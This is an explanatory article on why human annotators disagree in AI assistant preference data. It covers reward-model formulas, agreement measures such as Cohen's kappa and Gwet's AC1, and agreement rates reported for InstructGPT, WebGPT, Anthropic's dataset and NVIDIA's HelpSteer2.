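# Where annotators disagree in AI assistant preference data

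## How preference data are collected and how agreement is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further on human judgements of their answers. In most of these judgements, an annotator, who may be a crowdworker, a contractor or an expert, sees a prompt with two candidate responses and chooses the better one. The prompt and its two responses make up a preference pair. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train the model to give answers that annotators favour, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

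Two annotators comparing the same pair of responses often choose differently. They may disagree about style (length, format, technical level and manner) or substance (whether a response is true and whether its advice is good). The distinction matters to developers because an assistant can give long answers to users who want them and short answers to those who don't, but a false answer is wrong for every user.

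### How a choice becomes a reward

MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators. Annotators could pick either response or call a tie, and those who picked one also marked it as slightly or significantly better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one MultiPref pair to illustrate a dispute over length. The prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response takes 356 words to work through a numbered list of factors to consider, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste.

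Other projects collect the same kind of information in different formats. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators score each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and researchers infer a preference from the difference in scores. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. In every format, the preferred response is only the best of those shown, and Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses in a pair can be wrong.

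Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps. They first trained a language model to imitate answers that annotators had written. They then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that the reward model gave its responses higher numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from the version trained in the first step.

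The middle step usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When two responses have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to choose either. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 75% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

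Suppose two of the four annotators strongly prefer the long necklace answer and two strongly prefer the short one. The formula can do no better than give both responses the same score, just as it would for two responses that nobody could tell apart. One score per response can show which answer is ahead and by how much, but not how much people differ. Many developers discard even more information by reducing the annotators' choices to a majority vote before training, so a three-to-one split enters the data as a win with no record of the dissent. In the third step, the assistant learns to produce whatever scores highest, and the dissenting annotator's taste has no influence left. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the general point that the way developers pool such judgements determines which interpretations a model can learn from at all.

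Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a model's scores for two responses identifies the pairs that annotators dispute. They used 500 held-out pairs from each dataset and a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of sharply disputed pairs from agreed ones. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether trained on the majority vote or on every annotator's choice. Models that predict a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and picked the preferred response about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. A model that predicts variance can therefore learn something about disagreement, although scores near 0.6 are still weak.

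### The agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of preference pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% for the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data. The rate includes agreement by chance, and two people who flipped coins would agree on about half of all pairs.

Cohen's kappa takes the floor into account:

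kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator uses each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and it turns negative when annotators agree less often than chance predicts. With two equally popular options p_e is 0.5, so 72.6% agreement gives (0.726 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.45. In this special case kappa is simply 2p_o − 1, and each percentage point of agreement is worth 0.02. The special case fits most preference pairs fairly well, because it is arbitrary which response appears as A and which as B. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports both figures for one set of choices: 72.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.421, where the shortcut would give 0.44. (The paper uses Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two annotators.)

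Three further measures appear in this literature.

Quadratic-weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered scales. Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, whether two annotators chose 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. The quadratic version weights each mismatch by the square of its distance, so a one-step mismatch counts as 1 and a four-step mismatch as 16. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed weighted disagreement to that expected by chance. Annotators who often differ by one step but rarely by more can have a poor plain kappa and a good weighted one, so it is unsafe to compare the two kinds directly.

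Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. It accepts any number of annotators, several kinds of scale and missing judgements, so it suits large datasets in which no annotator sees every pair. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends alpha for such datasets and reserves Cohen's kappa for studies with two annotators.

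The intraclass correlation for numerical scores is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the responses rather than differences between annotators. Researchers can compute it for one annotator or for the average of a panel, and the choice makes a large difference because averaging cancels individual quirks. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, below the usual standard for reliable data, while the intraclass correlation for panel averages was 0.802. A panel's average can be reliable even when its members differ a good deal, so a reader who wants to know how often people disagree needs the single-annotator figure.

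### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa can mislead badly when almost every response deserves the same label. Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 responses is coherent, with these results:

| | Second annotator: coherent | Second annotator: incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: coherent | 90 | 5 |
| First annotator: incoherent | 5 | 0 |

Two annotators agree on whether a response is coherent for 90 out of 100 responses. Each calls 95% of the responses coherent, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes these counts among the hypothetical tables it uses to compare measures of agreement.

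The effect also appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) discusses two veterinary examiners who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53, or 88%. Kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

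A low kappa therefore need not mean frequent disagreement, since it can hide easy agreements like the 90 in the table above. But it isn't necessarily an error either. The annotators in the table never agree on which responses are incoherent, which the agreement rate hides and which should worry anyone who wants to filter out incoherent responses. Critics also object to kappa's baseline. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* repeats the complaint that kappa treats annotators as if they always guessed, so two people who call most responses coherent because most are coherent get no credit for being right.

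Gwet's AC1, one alternative, keeps kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of responses that get the more common label. For the coherence table, chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. On one yes-or-no item in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, to which annotators answered yes only 11.8% of the time, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that skewed labels can deflate Krippendorff's alpha too, and for that reason reports raw agreement next to both coefficients. The coherence example is a good argument for reporting both percentages and chance-corrected scores, though Kraus and Kroll recommend replacing percentages with chance-corrected scores.

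When annotators make an overall choice between responses A and B, they choose each about half the time, so a low kappa means they disagree often. Ratings of a single dimension, such as coherence or correctness, can be heavily skewed, so one dimension may have a lower kappa than another only because fewer responses fail on it.

### Ties and slight preferences

Every figure so far also depends on which answers the interface allows. Take two annotators who judge 100 pairs with a tie option. On 60 pairs they choose the same response, on 10 they choose opposite responses, on 10 both call a tie, and on the remaining 20 one calls a tie and the other picks a response. If each annotator ties equally often and favours neither A nor B overall, the same judgements give three different results:

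| Treatment of ties | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as a third option | 70% | 0.53 |
| Researchers drop every pair with a tie | 86% | 0.71 |
| Annotators must choose, and flip a coin where they would have tied | 75% | 0.50 |

Developers have handled ties in three ways, all defensible. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties in their ranking interface, then dropped them when training the reward model. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, with no middle, which forces a choice. Anthropic still reduced the eight-point answers to a win or loss for training, so a weak preference counted as much as a strong one.

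The scale also changes how often ties occur. In *LH-Bench* (2026), an AI judge called ties in 26.9% of 275 comparisons on a three-point scale and in 13.8% on a five-point scale. Human experts judging the same material called ties in 13.1%.

Slight preferences raise a similar problem. If one annotator finds A slightly better and another finds B slightly better, a strict count records a disagreement, though both might have accepted a tie. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a pair as having diverging preferences only if annotators choose opposite responses and at least one of the choices is more than slight. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge. If a pair counts only when at least one annotator finds A significantly better and another finds B significantly better, the shares fall to 11% and 15%, and HelpSteer2 becomes the more contentious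 dataset.

### Where disagreement can come from

A split vote on the necklace question could have at least five origins.

Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake through fatigue, haste or a misplaced click. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical annotator in PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they rated. Some of those gaps may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical.

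Annotators may disagree because they read the request differently. One may think the user wants a verdict, while another thinks the user wants help thinking the matter through. Annotators usually judge prompts that somebody else wrote, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator can misunderstand what the user meant.

Annotators may interpret a comparison the same way but have different tastes. In its instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI warned against "overly long or rambling answers", but people disagree about what counts as too long or rambling.

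The annotators may know different things. One who knows about jewellery could catch a mistake in the longer answer that the others miss.

Annotators may also disagree because they hold different values. The necklace question gives little scope for this, but another MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other begins to list some. Annotators who understand both responses can still disagree about which is better. Instructions also affect these choices. OpenAI told its annotators to prioritize helpfulness when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

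Kraus and Kroll sort disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experience. They would remove the noise and keep the signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws much the same line between label noise and preference ambiguity. Removing disagreement is risky, however, because strict guidelines can make annotators agree on something few people believe. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of researchers who classified television programmes by violence and pursued agreement so single-mindedly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

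Votes alone do not show why annotators disagreed. A two-to-two split looks the same whether two annotators were careless or two had spotted an error, and the overall agreement rate does not identify the cause either. Suppose every pair in one dataset has a clearly better response, and each annotator misses it 16% of the time through carelessness. In another dataset, everyone agrees on 45% of the pairs and tastes divide evenly on the rest. Both have an agreement rate of about 73%. Having four annotators per pair would help distinguish them, since two-to-two splits would make up about 11% of the first dataset and 21% of the second. But these splits would be just as common as in the second dataset if the contested pairs depended on facts that nobody had checked and everyone was guessing.

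## Agreement rates reported by the makers of the datasets

The best-known agreement rates come from four projects published between 2020 and 2022. In each, the researchers who collected the preferences also measured agreement, mainly to check the quality of their data, and reported it in a few sentences.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues (2021) trained a model to search the web and cite what it found, and annotators compared pairs of answers, each with its references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers, for tasks ranging from brainstorming to summarization. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement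 Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic dataset whose annotators chatted with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one.

| Source | Who was compared | Agreement rate | Which pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% | Summaries from one small model |
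| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 77 ± 2% | Summaries from the same small model |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 73 ± 3% | Training data (estimate) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 72% | Training data |
| Nakano and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 74% | About 100 shared comparisons |
| Nakano and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 73% | About 100 shared comparisons |
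| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% | Responses to mixed requests |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% | Responses to mixed requests |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | About 63% | Apparently some 320 test examples |

Most of these rates are close to 73%, and so is the 72.1% in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* from 2026. But the projects differ in who judged, how they counted ties and how similar the two responses were. Tie counting and response similarity can each move a rate by 10 points or more, so the table is not a ranking.

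The margins of error reported by Stiennon and colleagues appear to be standard errors, because their appendix gives nearly identical margins under that name. Ouyang and colleagues describe theirs as 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide. As a 95% confidence interval, the 73 ± 4% agreement among the researchers in the Stiennon paper becomes roughly 73 ± 8%. That range is too wide to conclude that annotators agreed with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with each other.

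Some projects report a chance-corrected coefficient, which doesn't belong in the table. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of models from Meta, uses Gwet's AC1 and its extension to ordered scales, AC2. Three annotators judged each comparison, but these were evaluations of finished models, not the data that trained them. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports an average AC2 of 0.72 among people who rated sessions with conversational agents. This can't be compared directly with the 72.6% for InstructGPT, because on a two-way choice with both options equally popular, a coefficient of 0.72 would require 86% agreement.

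### Who the annotators were

Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators to judge summaries as the researchers did. New recruits compared summaries from a common set, and for some pairs they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers during the project. The 77% agreement rate therefore partly measures how well the training worked, and careful readers without that training might have agreed less.

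Nakano and colleagues also selected their annotators, through a paid trial of a few hours. Most of the annotators had at least an undergraduate degree, and they spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Even so, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

InstructGPT reports the only direct comparison between screened and unscreened annotators. The unscreened annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and the screened annotators 72.6%, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The screened group produced the training data. To join it, candidates had to do well on four measures: agreement with the researchers on which content was sensitive, agreement with them on which responses were better, how well they wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. The researchers looked for about 75% on each of the two agreement measures.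 Ouyang and colleagues hired the unscreened group from the same vendors and used none of its judgements for training.

The higher agreement among unscreened annotators is weak evidence that screening lowers agreement. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a team sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and such a team might disagree more. But the unscreened annotators worked on evaluations, which often compared InstructGPT with the much weaker GPT-3, and annotators agree more easily when one response is much better. Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether the two groups judged the same pairs, so the responses could explain the difference.

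Bai and colleagues at Anthropic looked for annotators who wrote well and held varied conversations, rather than filtering them by agreement. Their theory was that such people would also judge well, and they let the annotators decide what counted as helpful. They call the resulting 63% agreement rate poor and note that it is lower than the rates for the summaries and InstructGPT.

The annotators may not be to blame for all of that disagreement. In Anthropic's data, the annotator wrote the user's side of the conversation and knew what it was meant to achieve, whereas a researcher who judged the pair later had to guess. The test set also mixed requests for help with attempts to provoke harm. The 63% seems to come from the roughly 320 examples that Bai and colleagues used to compare themselves, the annotators and a reward model. They suspect this sample was unrepresentative, because the reward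 model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set. With 320 examples, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points in either direction.

The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, although it was trained only on annotators' choices. Training on thousands of choices averages over many people, so one person's mistakes and quirks have less effect on the model's output.

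High agreement also does not guarantee useful data. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out annotators who agreed less with others did not improve the reward model. Low-confidence choices were less useful for training than confident ones, but still worth keeping.

### Ties and weak preferences

Stiennon and colleagues excluded every comparison on which either annotator was indifferent. Nakano and colleagues kept ties, and counted a comparison as half an agreement when only one annotator called a tie. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, dropping ties gave an agreement rate of 86%. Nakano and colleagues' method would give 80%, from 60 matching choices, 10 shared ties and half of the 20 pairs on which only one annotator called a tie. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain how they counted ties in their two rates.

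Annotators of the summaries also marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. The researchers ignored these ratings when they measured agreement, so two annotators who slightly preferred different summaries counted as fully disagreeing.

Anthropic kept a comparison only if the annotator marked a preference stronger than the weakest option. If Bai and colleagues had included the other pairs, agreement would probably have been below 63%, because those are the pairs on which a second person would be most likely to choose differently.

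### The gap in quality between the two responses

People agree more easily when one response is much better. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how quickly agreement should change. At a score gap of 1.1, where each annotator has a 75% chance of choosing the better response, two annotators agree when both choose it or both miss it:

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, or 62.5%.

With a gap of 3, they agree on about 91% of pairs. The agreement rate between the same two people can therefore vary widely with the responses they see.

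Stiennon and colleagues measured how their own agreement varied with the pairs they compared. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from a single model trained by reinforcement learning, sampled to vary a good deal. When one summary came from a weaker model and the other from the person who wrote the post, they agreed about 80% of the time. The same researchers applied the same standard to both kinds of pairs, so the 15-point difference must come largely from the pairs. Agreement among annotators ranged from about 65% for the least skilled on hard pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on easy ones, so that range reflects skill as well as difficulty.

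Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they discussed. Discussion would not remove so much disagreement if most of it came from firm differences in taste. Discussion could reveal that someone had missed a detail, or settle what a summary was supposed to do. But colleagues trying to define a common standard have good reason to give way to one another, and the researchers do not say how they picked the pairs they discussed.

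To remove differences between models from the picture, they also compared pairs in which the same model had written both summaries under the same settings:

| Model that wrote both summaries | Agreement between two annotators | Agreement between an annotator and several others combined |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained on human-written summaries | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 74.4 ± 2.0% |
| Larger model, trained on human-written summaries | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 73.1 ± 2.9% |
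| Larger model, also trained on human preferences | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 66.0 ± 7.6% |
| Larger model, summarizing news articles | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 74.5 ± 6.8% |

The model trained on preferences has the lowest agreement rate, possibly because training left it with fewer bad summaries for annotators to reject, but the margin of error is too wide to be sure. *Llama 2* reports the same pattern for finished assistants. Annotators agreed more when one of Meta's models was compared with a clearly weaker model, Falcon, than when the two models had similar win rates, as Meta's largest model and ChatGPT did.

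A low agreement rate can therefore be a sign of good responses. Bai and colleagues note that as responses improve, reliably identifying the best one should become harder. Many of their pairs came from a single model, which may partly explain the 63% agreement rate. Conversely, a developer could raise an agreement rate by pairing strong responses with weak ones, without finding better annotators or writing clearer instructions.

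### Two ways to reach 72.6%

As the two imaginary datasets described earlier showed, the same overall rate can come from disagreement spread thinly over every pair or concentrated in some of them. A short calculation explains why. Suppose a share p of all possible annotators would choose response A. Two annotators drawn at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². Averaged over a dataset,

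agreement rate = 1/2 + 2 × the average of (p − 1/2)².

The agreement rate depends only on the average of (p − 1/2)² across pairs, where p is the share of annotators who prefer one of the two responses, so datasets with very different pairs can have the same rate. A rate of 72.6% requires an average of 0.113. This could mean that annotators split about 84% to 16% on every pair. It could also mean that they are unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, since two annotators always agree on a unanimous pair and agree half the time on an evenly split one.

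A developer using the first dataset could nearly always identify the favoured response by adding a few annotators per pair. In the second dataset, over half the pairs have no favoured response, so the result of a majority vote on them depends on which annotators happened to be asked.

Four annotators per pair would help to separate the two cases, but three would not:

| Expected result | Every pair splits 84 to 16 | 45% unanimous, 55% coin flips |
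|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Three annotators all agree | 59% | 59% |
| Four annotators all agree | 49% | 52% |
| Four annotators split two to two | 11% | 21% |

The result for three annotators isn't a coincidence of rounding, because the chance that all three agree depends on p only through p(1 − p), and the agreement rate determines the average of p(1 − p).

Most of the training data have far fewer than four judgements per pair. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the cost, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. They add that repeated labelling could show where annotators disagree, and that the average preference may be the wrong target there. Stiennon and colleagues also usually collected one judgement per pair, though 10–20% of each annotator's work came from a shared pool. In Anthropic's interface, the person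 holding the conversation made the choice, so each pair normally had one judgement. For WebGPT, every annotator completed the same 100 or so comparisons, which would be enough to separate the two cases, but Nakano and colleagues report only the averages.

The summaries allow a rough test of how disagreement is spread across pairs. On pairs with enough shared judgements, Stiennon and colleagues replaced a single annotator's choice with the majority choice of three, and agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If annotators were either unanimous or choosing at random on every pair, this should have made no difference, because the majority of three random choices is still random. If every pair had the same uneven split, and researchers chose as annotators did, agreement should have risen to about 78%, which is much closer to the observed 77%. The same-model comparisons also favour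 uneven splits, because in all four sets an annotator agreed more with several others combined than with one other person.

Most of the disagreement over summaries therefore seems to involve pairs in which one summary is generally preferred, although the samples are small and Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the 77%. The same may not be true of InstructGPT's data, because its annotators faced a far wider range of requests and often had to guess what the customer wanted. The summary annotators had instructions for a single task and could check each summary against a post of a few paragraphs.

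A majority preference for one response also doesn't mean that the minority is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on the groups used in training, so the average preference of one group carried over well to another. But these reward models had no information about who was judging. If every group contained a similar minority who liked short answers, the models would do equally well on every group and still be wrong about that minority each time.

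Researchers also have to sort repeated judgements by prompt type or response dimension to find out what people disagree about. If half of a dataset were factual questions with 90% agreement and half were requests for advice with 55%, the overall rate would be 72.5%, and it would be the same if the two figures were reversed.

### Agreement and accuracy

None of these rates measures whether annotators chose the more accurate response, because two people who both miss a false claim count as agreeing. Bai and colleagues told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Their annotators often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work.

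WebGPT's annotators had more help from their full procedure, which asked them to rate the references and mark how well each claim was supported before choosing an answer. But most of these steps were optional 90% of the time, and Nakano and colleagues did not require annotators to research independently whether claims were true, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if it had a reliable reference or was common knowledge. The 73% therefore measures agreement on overall usefulness, for which the support of claims was the highest of several priorities.

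Annotators can also disagree about how much an error should matter. Stiennon and colleagues give an example they chose from ten disputed pairs. In the text being summarized, a woman planning her wedding is anxious about shopping for a dress, because her mother left when she was 14 and she fears she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers the dress and the bridal party but wrongly states that she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second.

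The instructions could support either choice. They ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy, but said there were no hard and fast rules for trading one against the other. The dispute is about substance in either case. Some of the four may have missed the error, while others may have seen it and decided that leaving out half the story was worse.

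## Agreement broken down by prompt type and response dimension

To find out what annotators disagree about, researchers can ask them to score several response dimensions separately, or sort the prompts by type, and then measure agreement for each dimension or type. Filtering and differences in how widely the scores vary can make one dimension or type look more contested than another when it isn't.

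### Scores on five dimensions

The chip maker NVIDIA collected separate scores for each response dimension in its HelpSteer datasets. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. Helpfulness is the overall verdict. Correctness means the response includes all the pertinent facts and makes no errors, and coherence means it is consistent and clear. Complexity ranges from text that anyone with basic language skills could write to text that only an expert could write. Verbosity is the amount of detail.

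In that first dataset only one annotator scored each response, so there was no agreement to measure. For its successor, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used at least three annotators per response and report quadratic-weighted kappas at three stages:

| Dimension | At the start | After changes to the process | After the last filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
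| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The first column describes the early annotations. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, changed several things at once between the first and second columns. They clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation and how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation, and removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others or whom it did not trust. When a response had more than three annotations, only the three that agreed most stayed in the data.

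For the last column, Wang and colleagues also removed pairs in which the helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, they and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations.

Three annotators scored each response, and two more joined if the first three gave helpfulness scores more than two points apart on a five-point scale. Responses had an average of 3.41 annotators. If two people joined each time, annotators disagreed this seriously on about a fifth of the responses.

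### What filtering does to agreement

Keeping the three closest annotations out of five raises agreement even if nobody's judgement improves. Suppose five annotators choose between two responses by flipping coins. At least three of their choices must match. Keeping only three matching choices raises agreement from 50% to 100%, and kappa from 0 to 1.

Removing the disputed responses has a similar effect. Suppose three annotators each score every response at random from 0 to 4, so their quadratic-weighted kappa is 0. Dropping every response with scores more than two points apart removes 48% of the responses and raises kappa to 0.5 on the rest.

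The effect was smaller in HelpSteer2, because its annotators were not guessing and its last filter removed far less than 48%. Some of the improvement must be real, since clearer guidelines settle some disputes, but the table can't show how much came from the guidelines and how much from discarding annotations. The final 0.791 measures the consistency of the published data and is much too high as an estimate of how much people agree about an assistant's responses. Zhang and colleagues restored the annotations that NVIDIA had left out and calculated a kappa of 0.389, apparently for the preferences they inferred from the helpfulness scores.

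Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA filtered out noisy scores because they thought these would make it harder for a reward model to learn what makes a response good. They allowed scores to differ by up to two points because some disagreement reflects personal preference. In earlier work on Reddit summaries, leaving out annotators who agreed less with others did not improve the reward model.

The last filter also affected the dimensions unequally, because it used only helpfulness scores. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.94, so removing disagreements about helpfulness also removes most disagreements about correctness. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so most disagreements about it remained. The filter raised kappa by 0.078 for correctness and by 0.012 for verbosity. The gap in kappa between the two was 0.13 in the initial collection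 and almost 0.25 at the end, so the first column is better for comparing them.

### Whether style is more contested than correctness

Even in the first column, kappa is higher for correctness than for verbosity, complexity or coherence. Correctness scores also vary much more from one response to another, which by itself raises kappa. The higher kappa therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people mostly agree about facts and disagree about style.

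If two annotators use the scale in the same way, the average squared difference expected by chance is twice the variance of the scores. Quadratic-weighted kappa is the share of it that agreement removes, so the typical difference between two annotators is roughly

√(2 × (1 − kappa) × variance).

Applying this to the final kappas and the standard deviations that Wang and colleagues publish gives the last column below:

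| Dimension | Standard deviation of scores | Final kappa | Typical difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 0.791 | 0.82 |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.793 | 0.82 |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | 0.548 | 0.72 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.427 | 0.75 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.428 | 0.69 |

Annotators' scores differ by slightly more points on correctness than on any of the three dimensions with lower kappas. This calculation is rough because the published standard deviations may describe averages over several annotators. If they do, single scores vary more than assumed in the table, and the typical difference is between 0.85 and 0.95 points on every dimension. Under either assumption, annotators differ about as much on correctness as on verbosity.

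These figures also come from data that NVIDIA had filtered for agreement on helpfulness, and so in effect for agreement on correctness. If the scores were equally spread out in the initial collection, annotators in that collection differed by about 1.3 points on correctness and by less than 0.9 on verbosity, complexity and coherence.

Coherence is the clearest case of a misleading kappa, because it has one of the two lowest final kappas but also the smallest typical difference. The average score is 3.64 out of 4, so most responses are at or near the top of the scale, and annotators have few real differences to agree about. This is the prevalence problem from the table of 100 coherent and incoherent responses.

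A point on the correctness scale is not equivalent to a point on the verbosity scale, so it would be wrong to conclude instead that correctness is the more contested dimension. Kappa is still the right measure for a developer who wants to know how well one annotator's score separates good responses from bad ones, and by that measure correctness scores are more reliable than verbosity scores.

The definitions limit what the comparison can show about taste. A verbosity score records how much detail a response contains, not whether the annotator likes it. Two annotators could both give the 356-word necklace answer a 3 for verbosity and still disagree about whether it is better than the 53-word one, and that disagreement would appear in the helpfulness scores. Correctness covers completeness as well as errors, so an annotator who wants a fuller answer can mark a short one down for leaving out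 pertinent facts. Some disagreements about correctness may therefore be about how much an answer should cover.

Wang and colleagues also excluded prompts that contained code from HelpSteer2 because their annotators had no expertise in programming. Annotators might have struggled to judge correctness on those prompts.

### Correctness and helpfulness

Zhang and colleagues cite the correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness as evidence that an individual's view of whether a response is correct almost perfectly matches that individual's view of its overall quality. The correlation does not measure whether two individuals agree about correctness.

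Suppose a response contains an error. One annotator misses it and scores the response 4 for both correctness and helpfulness. Another notices it and gives 1 for both. Each annotator's correctness score matches their helpfulness score, but the two annotators are three points apart on both dimensions.

In the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone, which has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, accounts for 72.7%, so the other three add almost nothing. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for about 89%.

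Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that newer models nearly always write coherently, so helpfulness now depends mainly on getting the facts right. Another explanation is that annotators form a general impression of a response and let it determine both scores. Someone who finds an answer tiresome may mark it down for correctness too, without finding an error.

The kappas for helpfulness and correctness are within 0.01 of each other at each of the three stages. If annotators agreed about the facts and disagreed about helpfulness only because of taste, correctness should have a clearly higher kappa. Either most disputes about helpfulness are also disputes about facts or completeness, or the correctness scores partly reflect how much annotators liked the response. The kappas fit both explanations, but the second deserves some weight because researchers who read disputed HelpSteer2 pairs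 attributed far more of the disagreements to style than to errors.

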